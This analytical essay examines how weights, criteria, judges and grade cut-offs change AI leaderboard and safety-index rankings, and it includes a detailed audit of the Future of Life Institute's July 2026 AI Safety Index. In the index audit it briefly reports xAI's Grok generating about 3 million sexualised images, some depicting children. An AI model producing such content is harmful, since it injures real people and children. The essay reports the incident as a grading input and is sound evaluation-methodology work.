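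*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that equal weights predicted outcomes such as graduate students' grades about as well as weights fitted to the data. Even random weights did better than expert judges, provided each predictor counted in the right direction. This is a good reason not to spend months refining weights when the criteria agree. But Dawes could check predictions against known outcomes, which safety scores usually lack, and many safety criteria trade off against each other, such as refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

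Changing the weights can reverse the order of two systems with close scores, even when the composite scores under the two sets of weights are highly correlated. Suppose composite scores have a standard deviation of 10 and correlate at 0.98 under the two sets of weights above. Reversing the weights will then typically shift the gap between two systems by about 3 points. That would hardly matter for a 20-point lead, but it could easily undo A's lead of 2.5 points.

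Two criteria that correlate positively across a whole ranking may also correlate negatively among the systems at the top. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, examined 4,576 models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard v2, which averages six benchmarks. Scores on MATH (competition mathematics) and MuSR (multi-step reasoning about stories) had a correlation of about 0.5, partly because larger models did better on both. Among 188 better-known models, the correlation was −0.64. Sha and Zhao prove that if two benchmarks have a correlation of ρ, no positively weighted composite of them can correlate above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both. For these 188 models the limit is 0.42, so a combined score could not describe both skills well. The 188 are a curated selection and the pattern may not hold elsewhere, but a validator should check correlations among the systems that readers are choosing between.

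### A new leader on an almost unchanged leaderboard

The same leaderboard shows that a ranking can be stable overall but fragile at the top. Of its six benchmarks, MMLU-Pro looks like the safest to remove because it ranks models almost identically to BBH, with a correlation of 0.96. When Sha and Zhao removed it, Kendall's τ between the old and new rankings was 0.946, and nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. But the leader fell to fourth place, and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places.

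They also drew 10,000 sets of random weights at each of several settings, which differ in how close to equal the weights stay. The middle column below is calculated from their settings.

| Random weights | Standard deviation of each weight | Runs with a new leader |
|---|---|---|
| All weightings equally likely | 14 points | 38% |
| Moderate changes | 7 points | 19% |
| Small changes | 5 points | 12% |

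With equal weighting, each benchmark counts for 16.7% of the total, and moderate changes typically move that weight to between about 10% and 23%. Sha and Zhao conclude that the top spot is "a weighting convention", which seems too strong because the original leader kept first place in 81% of the runs with moderate changes and nearly 90% of those with small changes. It is fairer to conclude that the leader is a strong model whose lead over the next few is too small to mean much. The leader ranked only 441st on MATH, so someone who needs a model for mathematics should ignore the total anyway.

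A high τ says little about first place because it counts all pairs of systems equally. If there are no ties,

τ = 1 − 2 × (share of pairs that change order)

How much a change of winner lowers τ depends on how many systems are ranked. The 4,576 models form about 10.5 million pairs, and a τ of 0.946 means that 2.7% of them, or roughly 280,000, changed order. Moving the leader to fourth place while the other models keep their order reverses only three pairs, far too few to affect the third decimal place of τ. In a ranking of three systems, swapping the first two lowers τ from 1 to 0.33.

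### A leaderboard whose leader is secure

*FinTrace* (Cao, Li et al., 2026) tested 13 language models on financial tasks that require calling outside data tools. The overall score is the plain average of nine metrics, including whether a model picks the right tools, avoids duplicate calls and gives a correct final answer. Removing one metric at a time left the ranking unchanged in five cases, and in the other four the new ranking correlated with the original at τ = 0.974. Three other ways of combining the metrics also gave 0.974: equal weight for algorithmic and LLM-judged metrics, equal weight for three groups of metrics, and the median.

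With 13 models there are 78 pairs, so 0.974 means that exactly one pair swapped. The figure would be the same if that pair were the top two, but recalculating from the published results shows that the swaps were all lower down. Removing step efficiency, for instance, exchanges fifth and sixth place, where the models were 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. All the models that swapped were neighbours no more than 0.013 apart, while Claude Opus 4.6 leads Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.038.

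Cao and colleagues describe a τ of 0.8 as a conventional threshold for strong agreement. With 13 models, the leader could fall to eighth place while the others kept their order, and τ would still be 0.82. A threshold like this is therefore a poor test of a claim about which model ranks first.

Dominance is much stronger evidence. On the published figures, Opus 4.6 dominates Sonnet 4.6, matching or beating it on all nine metrics, so no choice of weights in an average could reverse their order. Opus 4.6 dominates eight of the other 12 models. GPT-5.4 is one of the four exceptions, because it took fewer steps and gave more correct final answers. With the other metrics weighted equally, GPT-5.4 would overtake Opus 4.6 only if final-answer correctness made up more than 48% of the score.

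Changing the judge affected the top places more than changing the weights did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had rated all the models, including itself and Opus 4.6, on six of the metrics. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated them instead, Opus 4.6 stayed first, but its lead over GPT-5.4 shrank from 0.051 to 0.033. GPT-5.4 also overtook Sonnet 4.6 for second place, which had looked secure when only the weights were changed.

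The two leaderboards differ partly in size. One with thousands of entries is likely to have several models just behind the leader, while one with 13 may have a clear gap at the top. Neither result is necessarily typical of AI rankings, but the gap between first and second place is a good guide to which result to expect.

### How often near ties reverse

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, measured how far the ranking of two models less than one percentage point apart depends on which questions are counted, rather than on the weights of whole criteria. Some questions favour one family of models, such as Qwen or Llama, more than the models' general ability would predict. For each of five benchmarks, Zheng and Yang kept the half of the questions where this effect was smallest, while preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty.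 To avoid circularity, they chose the questions using one group of developers' models and ranked the models of another group.

Any shorter test will reverse the order of some close pairs by chance, so they drew 1,000 random selections of the same length and mix for comparison.

| Benchmark | Overall τ | Close pairs reversed | Reversed by a typical random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.924 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
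| BBH | 0.915 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 0.930 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.948 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 0.900 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

Overall, only 2.5% to 4.2% of pairs from different families changed order, but the rate was about ten times as high among close pairs. On MMLU-Pro, close pairs reversed nearly as often as the 50% expected if the original order did not predict the new one. On WinoGrande, removing the questions that favoured particular families made no more difference than removing questions at random, but random removal still reversed a third of the close pairs.

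The new selection may not be the better test, because a question may favour a family that has a real skill the general measure of ability missed. Family favouritism also explains only part of the effect, since close pairs from the same family reversed about 10 percentage points more often than under random selections. Reports of a composite score should include how often close pairs reverse as well as the overall τ. Buyers shouldn't base a purchase on a published lead of less than a point without a test of this kind.

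### Quality scores that reversed a medical conclusion

The clearest case of a score's design changing a practical conclusion comes from medicine. Researchers who combine clinical trial results often score each trial's quality and put more trust in the trials that score well. In *The Hazards of Scoring the Quality of Clinical Trials for Meta-analysis*, Jüni, Witschi and colleagues (1999) applied 25 of these scoring scales to the same 17 trials, which compared a newer form of heparin with the standard form for preventing blood clots after surgery.

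Each scale was used to divide the trials into high and low quality. With six of the scales, the newer drug looked better than the old one only in the low-quality trials. With seven others, it looked better only in the high-quality trials. The remaining 12 scales gave similar results for both groups. A doctor who trusted only high-quality trials could therefore have concluded that the newer drug was better or that it was not, depending on which scale the reviewers had picked.

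Only seventeen trials were divided into two groups, so chance probably contributed to the disagreement. The scales differed in their criteria as well as their weights, which makes this a harsher test than changing the weights of one score. But the variation was realistic, because reviewers had to choose among these scales.

Jüni and colleagues then looked at individual aspects of trial quality and found one that was clearly related to the results. Trials showed larger benefits when the people assessing patients knew who had received which drug. Many scales hid this by combining it with less relevant items in a total. The researchers recommended deciding in advance which aspects of quality matter and examining each one separately. A company safety score can hide an important practice in the same way.

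### When the contents of an index change

Changes to a published index provide a natural test of how far its ranking depends on its criteria and weights. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and compares AI models, combines evaluations of coding, science, general knowledge and office work into its Intelligence Index. In early August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led version 4.1.1 of the index with a score of 63. A month later, Artificial Analysis released version 4.2, which added two evaluations of work with business documents and dropped a set of science questions that models had nearly mastered. It also raised the weight on evaluations with private questions or answers from 20% to 40%. In this version, Claude Fable 5.1 came first and GPT-6 Astra second.

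Later in September, Artificial Analysis released version 4.3, which replaced one evaluation with a broader one and moved to a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that models complete by typing commands. The four category weights stayed the same. Fable 5.1 and Astra now both scored 53, followed by Opus 5 on 51, Fable 5 on 50, Muse Spark 1.3 on 48 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 47.

Changing the index's contents turned Fable 5.1's lead over Astra into a tie. Opus 5 lost first place between August and September because two newer models entered above it, and it still ranked ahead of the older Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score fell from 63 to 51 only because the evaluations changed. Scores from different versions of an index therefore can't be compared directly, even though they appear to share a scale.

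The tie at 53 is also hard to interpret because the totals are rounded. Astra scored 59.1% on the harder Terminal-Bench and Fable 5.1 scored 52.0%. At a weight of 10%, this difference gives Astra a 0.71-point advantage. Without Terminal-Bench, Fable 5.1 would lead unless Astra's unrounded total is more than 0.71 points higher. A buyer would do better to choose between the two based on the evaluation closest to the intended work, or on price. According to Artificial Analysis, an average task in the index cost $3.26 with Astra and $7.63 with Fable 5.1.

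Artificial Analysis has since changed the index again. Version 5.0.1 uses nine evaluations in four categories, and each category has 25% of the weight. An online gallery of models by Sebastian Raschka (2026) shows the same models' totals from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 side by side. Whenever publishers revise an index, they could score every current model under the old and new versions and list the pairs that changed places.

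### What these tests can't show

A ranking can pass every test in this section and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose an LLM judge gives longer answers higher ratings, so the wordiest system scores highest on all four criteria. That system will rank first under every set of weights and after the removal of any criterion. The tests vary how the ratings are combined, so they can't detect an error that all the ratings share. Detecting such an error requires evidence from outside the score, such as planted defects or later outcomes.

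A stable ranking may also fail to match a reader's priorities. Opus 4.6 is securely first in the financial leaderboard, but a bank that cares only about correct final answers would choose GPT-5.4, which scored 3.00 out of 5 on that metric, compared with 2.65 for Opus 4.6.

The opposite mistake is to reject a useful score because some set of weights reverses its ranking. If neither of two systems dominates the other, each ranks higher under some weights. In the invented example, even C ranks first if honesty has half the weight and the other criteria share the rest equally. A reversal matters only if someone who would use the score has a good reason to choose those weights.

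Weights taken from real uses are therefore more informative than random ones. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) tested 15 open-weight models on questions sorted by subject and skill, and 29.5% of model pairs ranked in a different order on science questions than on questions about art and sport. The researchers also built question sets for particular jobs. On the set for a legal chatbot, which required legal knowledge, reasoning and free-form answers, the top two models from a general test swapped places. A health service could do the same with the invented score by writing down how it would use the system and choosing weights to match before it looks at the ratings. If A and B are then within a few points of each other, it can treat them as tied and base the decision on a trial with its own patients' questions.

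## A worked audit of the AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes its AI Safety Index about twice a year. The July 2026 edition grades three Chinese companies (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai), the French company Mistral, and five companies from the United States and Britain (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI). In its summary, the institute says it wants to make safety practices visible and comparable so that companies feel pressure to improve. The claim to test is therefore roughly that companies near the top handle the risks of AI more responsibly than those near the bottom. Because this claim is about conduct, the index could succeed without predicting accidents, although many readers will assume it predicts them.

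The index has 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports, benchmark results, and a survey that five of the nine companies returned. Seven outside experts read this evidence and gave each company one letter grade per domain, though not every expert graded every domain. The experts don't grade the indicators separately, and the indicators have no fixed weights within a domain. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages the experts' grades within each domain. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

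The shared evidence has gaps. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims, and that it can't assess how much they spend on protecting their model files because they rarely disclose it. A company that protects its models badly might therefore lose few marks for it.

### A vague indicator and its grading scale

One of the six indicators in the Risk Assessment domain is "Pre-deployment External Safety Testing". In Appendix A, the Future of Life Institute asks reviewers to consider how comprehensive the tests are, as well as "the depth of access, and the autonomy of the evaluators". It doesn't say how much of each is enough or how to weigh one against another.

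OpenAI named several outside testers, including British and American government institutes, and gave at least one of them two to three weeks of continuous access. But the outside testing finished only after OpenAI's staff were already using the model widely. Meta's outside testing finished before broad internal use, but the evidence doesn't show whether the testers depended on Meta financially. Two reviewers could therefore disagree without either being wrong, one preferring OpenAI for the breadth of its testing and the other preferring Meta for its timing.

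Reviewers then have to combine this indicator with the other five into a single letter grade, using the scale below. The words in quotation marks are the institute's.

| Grade | Quality of testing | Outside review | Serious harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Comprehensive and state-of-the-art, with valid and reproducible results | "independent review" | "no serious harm potential" |
| B | Sound and valid, and good at drawing out the model's full abilities | "limited external review" | "well-controlled" |
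| C | Incomplete, with uneven validity or uneven success in drawing out abilities | "little external input" | "mostly controlled" |
| D | Fragmented, with weak validity and little success in drawing out abilities | "no external review" | "poorly controlled" |
| F | "No credible assessment" | (none given) | "uncontrolled" |

The scale doesn't define the difference between "limited external review", which fits a B, and "little external input", which fits a C. It also has no rule for a company with excellent internal tests and no outside review, so such a company could get anything from a B to a D. And it mixes the quality of a company's testing with the danger of its model, so under a literal reading, a company that tested a dangerous model perfectly couldn't get an A.

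Two of the six indicators also barely distinguish the companies. According to the institute, no company ran a human uplift trial (an experiment on whether a model makes people better at causing harm) on the flagship model the index considers. The evidence lists no independent review of safety evaluations at any of the nine companies. These gaps may lower every company's grade, but they can't affect the ranking much, however important the reviewers think they are.

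### Checks that outsiders can't run

The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so Anthropic's C+ for Risk Assessment could mean that every reviewer gave it about a C+, or that some gave it a B+ and others a D. Outsiders also can't test whether the ranking would change if one reviewer were removed, or whether a harsh reviewer graded only certain domains.

Because reviewers don't grade indicators, outsiders can't remove one indicator and recompute the ranking, or tell how much each one affected it. If two reviewers gave a company different grades, even the institute might not know whether they read the evidence differently or gave weight to different indicators.

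The institute leaves the weights open so that experts can emphasise the aspects they consider most critical. There is a good case for this. The nine Current Harms indicators include one for privacy settings and another for serious incidents. Researchers found that xAI's Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children. A formula with equal weights would treat that incident no more seriously than a poor privacy setting.

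But a reviewer who can choose the weights can also apply different weights to different companies. The institute reports that on military use of AI, reviewers "weighed this explicitly only for Anthropic", although it describes military work by several other companies. The reviewers may have taken that work into account without mentioning it, but outsiders can't tell. The institute acknowledges a tension between reviewers' discretion and consistency. It could reduce the problem by asking reviewers to write down their weights before they read the evidence, and by publishing each reviewer's grades under a label such as "Reviewer 1".

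A domain grade may come from fewer reviewers than the full panel. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition, which had eight reviewers, prints every domain score to two decimal places. All eight of its Current Harms scores are possible averages of three letter grades. OpenAI's 1.77, for example, is 5.3/3. More graders could produce the same scores by coincidence, but most likely only three reviewers graded the domain, the minimum the institute allowed. With three graders, one reviewer who raises an F to a D- adds 0.23 to a company's domain score and 0.04 to its overall score. The overall scores of the fourth and fifth companies differed by 0.05.

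### Recomputing the ranking from the domain grades

The July edition gives numbers only for the overall scores, so anyone testing the weights has to start from the letter grades. The last column below and all the ranges, breakpoints and recalculated scores that follow are the author's calculations.

| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Published score | Average of letters |
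|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 | 2.55 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 | 1.95 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 | 0.45 |
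| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 | 0.12 |

The letter averages are all lower than the published scores because the institute appears to round scores down when it converts them to letters. In December, each of the 48 domain scores received the highest letter whose value it reached, so a 2.68 became a C+ because it fell short of the 2.7 needed for a B-. If the institute did the same in July, an F can mean any score from 0 to just under 0.7, and a D- any score from 0.7 to just under 1.0.

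The order of the top four companies depends little on the domain weights. Google DeepMind has a higher letter grade than Meta in every domain, so no set of weights could put Meta ahead. OpenAI's grade is at least as high as Google DeepMind's in every domain, so no set of weights could put Google DeepMind ahead on letter grades alone. The two companies have the same letter grade in three domains, and Google DeepMind could be slightly ahead in one of these. But OpenAI leads by 0.27 overall, so even then only a very lopsided set of weights could reverse the order.

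Anthropic's letter grades are also at or above OpenAI's in every domain, but the institute says that OpenAI leads in Risk Assessment, where both have a C+. A C+ covers a range of 0.4 points, so OpenAI's lead there must be less than 0.4 points. Given the published totals, OpenAI could overtake Anthropic only if Risk Assessment had more than half the weight.

Fifth place is much less certain. Z.ai has 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87, but averaging their letter grades puts Alibaba Cloud ahead by 0.68 to 0.57. The two have the same grades in five domains, and Alibaba Cloud has the better grade in Governance. Z.ai's published lead must therefore come from decimals that the letter grades leave out. If one reviewer had raised one of Alibaba Cloud's Fs to a D-, its overall score would have risen by at least 0.7/(7 × 6) = 0.017, more than the published gap. It would be fairer to call the two companies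 tied.

The evidence may contain a mistake that affects this pair. Alibaba Cloud's entry on incidents appears to include survey answers about emergency drills and shutting down faulty models, but Alibaba Cloud didn't return the survey. Z.ai did, and the institute elsewhere praises its incident response. If the answers are misplaced, some reviewers may have credited the wrong company.

When averages are computed from the letter grades, removing any one domain leaves the order of the top four unchanged. Lower down, removing Current Harms changes the order most, putting xAI (0.54) above Alibaba Cloud (0.48) and Z.ai (0.34). The exact domain scores are hidden, but xAI's overall score of 0.65 means that its six domain scores add up to about 3.9. Its F for Current Harms contributes between 0 and 0.7 of that, so its other five domains average between 0.64 and 0.78. The same calculation gives 0.66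 to 0.72 for Z.ai and 0.64 to 0.70 for Alibaba Cloud. These ranges overlap, so outsiders can't determine how the three would rank without Current Harms.

Meta's fourth place is more secure. Going by letter grades, Meta trails Z.ai by 1.0 on Current Harms and leads it by an average of 0.78 on the other domains, so Z.ai passes Meta only if Current Harms gets more than 0.78/1.78, or about 44%, of the weight. The exact scores hidden behind the letters could put this threshold anywhere from 38% to 49%. Alibaba Cloud would pass Meta at about 39%, again going by letter grades. Each domain now has 16.7% of the weight, so to rank either company above Meta, a reader would have to give Current Harms more than twice its present weight.

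Weighting each domain by its number of indicators is a less extreme alternative. It gives Information Sharing 10/37 of the total weight and Existential Safety 4/37, and it leaves the order of the letter averages unchanged.

### Equal benchmark results, unequal grades

Tests of the domain weights can't show whether the grades within a domain make sense. The lower places in the ranking depend most on Current Harms, and two grades in that domain are puzzling. Google DeepMind received a C and xAI an F, although the Future of Life Institute lists these results for the domain's four sets of benchmarks.

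| Benchmark set | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (higher is better) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| AIR-Bench (higher is better) | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| TrustLLM (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Center for AI Safety dashboard (lower is better) | 57.7 | 47.1 |

The benchmark averages therefore can't explain the gap of at least 1.3 points between the two grades. The other five indicators must account for it, and the reviewers' comments point mainly to the sexualised images. That judgment is defensible, but the institute describes benchmark performance as the "clearest dividing line in this domain", and it doesn't separate xAI from Google. xAI's F doesn't mean that its models fail more safety tests than Google's.

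Google DeepMind's benchmark figures also look unreliable. HELM Safety combines five tests, including BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes on which Google's model scored 0.00. The model's published average of 0.87 leaves out BBQ, and the average of all five tests is 0.70. Every other company's average includes BBQ. The zero probably reflects a technical fault, since guessing would get some answers right, so leaving it out may be the right choice. But the evidence sheet doesn't explain the omission, and a reviewer who looked only at the averages would have missed it.

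The AIR-Bench average has a different problem. Google DeepMind's average is listed as 0.77, but the four category scores beneath it run from 0.81 to 0.85. An average can't be lower than every score that goes into it, so at least one of these figures seems to be wrong. Readers can't tell whether either problem affected a grade, because the reviewers didn't have to say how they used each indicator.

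### How the cut-offs change the letters

In December 2025, OpenAI scored 2.31 and received a C+. In July it scored 2.28, and the institute's table shows a C with a downward arrow. The cut-off for a C+ is 2.3, so a fall of 0.03 lowered OpenAI's grade. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as far, from 2.08 to 2.01, but it kept its C because the cut-off for a C is 2.0. The text of the July edition still lists OpenAI's grade as a C+, next to the score of 2.28.

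Rounding down also affects two of the institute's main findings, which are that no company scored above a C+ and that three failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe. The next table shows what happens if each score is rounded to the nearest letter grade instead.

| Company | Score | Published letter | Nearest letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
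| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

With the other way of rounding, Anthropic would have a B- and only Mistral would fail. Neither way is wrong, and the companies' scores and order stay the same. But the finding that "three companies failed" depends on the cut-offs as well as the companies, and newspapers repeat findings of this kind.

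On the grading scale, a D- is worth 0.7 and an F is worth 0, while all other neighbouring grades are 0.3 or 0.4 apart. A reviewer's choice between a D- and an F therefore moves a company's score about twice as far as any other one-step choice. This matters most for the five lowest-scoring companies, which have 17 Fs among their 30 domain grades.

### What changed since December

The institute keeps most indicators the same between editions so that readers can follow each company over time. Between December and July, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A change in rank could reflect a change in the company, the indicators or the panel, and all three changed. The institute added two indicators to Current Harms, one on safety incidents and one on military use. Six reviewers served on both panels, two left and one joined. Mistral also entered the index, but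 it came last, so it didn't lower any other company's rank.

In the December ranking, only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI 1.17, Z.ai 1.12, Meta 1.10, DeepSeek 1.02 and Alibaba Cloud 0.98. The published domain scores reproduce these totals to within rounding, so the ranking can be recomputed exactly with any one domain removed. Without Safety Frameworks, Z.ai would have come fourth and Meta eighth. Without Information Sharing, Meta would have come fourth. The top three stay in the same order whichever domain is removed. A fall of a few places from xAI's position would therefore mean little by itself, but xAI's score fell by 0.52, far more than the spread of the whole group.

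The new indicators can explain only a small part of this. xAI already had an F in Current Harms in December, before the institute enlarged the domain. The sum of xAI's six domain scores fell by about 3.15 points, from 7.05 in December to about 3.9 in July. The next table shows where the fall could have come from.

| Domain | xAI in December | xAI in July | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Sharing | 2.20 | D | 0.9 to 1.2 |
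| Governance | 1.20 | F | 0.5 to 1.2 |
| Safety Frameworks | 1.50 | D | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Risk Assessment | 1.18 | D- | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Current Harms | 0.57 | F | at most 0.57 |
| Existential Safety | 0.40 | F | at most 0.4 |

Even if xAI scored zero on Current Harms, that would account for only 18% of the total. xAI would also rank behind Meta without that domain, since Meta leads on the other five by at least 1.38 to 0.78.

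xAI's lower score comes mainly from the unchanged domains, but its exact rank of seventh, behind Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, may depend on Current Harms, the domain that changed. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud improved to a C- in that domain, from a D and a D+ respectively. If it is excluded, nobody outside the institute can tell which of the three companies is ahead.

Part of the change may reflect what companies told the institute. xAI returned the survey in December but not in July, and Meta did the opposite. Returning the survey is one of the ten Information Sharing indicators, and the answers also supply evidence for other domains. In December, xAI had no public whistleblowing policy but described its whistleblower protections in the survey, and it received a D for Governance. In July it received an F. A company that stops answering questions becomes less transparent, so a lower grade for Information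 Sharing is fair, but it is less clear that the company's governance got worse.

The survey can't be the whole explanation. Meta also published a fuller safety framework and more of its test results, and the July reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment. The institute could separate some of these causes by recalculating the scores in both editions using only the six reviewers who served on both panels and only the 35 indicators that appear in both editions. It already has the data for this, except that limiting the indicators would require new grades for Current Harms, where the reviewers gave one letter for all nine indicators.

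### Another scoring of the same safety frameworks

A more detailed scoring exists for Safety Frameworks, one of the six domains. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for the Canadian company Cohere, with a median of 18%. The standard is deliberately demanding because it comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's 34% therefore can't be compared directly with the B- it received in the July index, but the order of the companies can be compared.

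Stelling and colleagues group the criteria under risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment (safeguards), and risk governance, and give each group a quarter of the weight. Within each group, they weight the criteria by their own view of each one's importance, and they publish the weights. They also publish the score, the supporting quotation and the reasoning for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. An outsider who disagrees with a rating can therefore change it and recompute the total, which nobody can do with the index.

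The evidence of reliability is weaker. One researcher scored the criteria under three of the headings and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. But the reviewers saw the existing scores, which may have influenced them, and the description of the process includes no agreement statistic. The scale also has vague steps. A criterion that a framework "partially" addresses gets 25%, and one that it "moderately" addresses gets 50%. The researchers acknowledge that reasonable people might disagree about where to draw the line between them.

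Five companies in the index also appear in the study.

| Company | 65-criteria study | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.65 | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.55 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.45 | C |
| Meta | 21% | 1.62 | C- |
| xAI | 16% | 1.50 | D |

The study and both editions of the index rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last. Only Google DeepMind and Meta change places, so Kendall's τ is 0.8. The December edition is the better comparison because the study covers an Anthropic framework from May 2025, which the company has since replaced.

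The index and the study rank the companies in nearly the same order, but their scores for Google DeepMind differ more than the rankings suggest. Google DeepMind was 0.10 points behind OpenAI and well ahead of Meta in the December index, but it is 13 percentage points behind OpenAI and level with Meta in the study. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments, especially on how it models risks, while Google DeepMind relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". They add that other assessments also count research and test results. That helps explain why the study differs from the overall index, but not why it differs from the index's Safety Frameworks domain, which is about published frameworks. The index's reviewers praised Google DeepMind for covering more kinds of risk, so they may have cared more about breadth than about firm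 commitments.

The order of companies with close scores depends on the study's weights. Google DeepMind would pass Meta if the weight of risk treatment rose from 25% to more than about 34%. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI depends on governance, where Anthropic scores 49% and OpenAI scores 35%. OpenAI would come first if governance had less than about 19% of the weight.

The agreement between the study and the index isn't independent confirmation, because the Future of Life Institute took its indicators for this domain from SaferAI. The index therefore has the same four headings as the study. SaferAI also supplied evidence, so only the scoring was separate. The similar order is some evidence that different scorers reach similar results when they use the same headings and much of the same material. If the headings omit something that makes a framework effective, both rankings miss it. Neither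 ranking shows whether a company follows its framework, and Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released a model without the test results it had promised in its framework.
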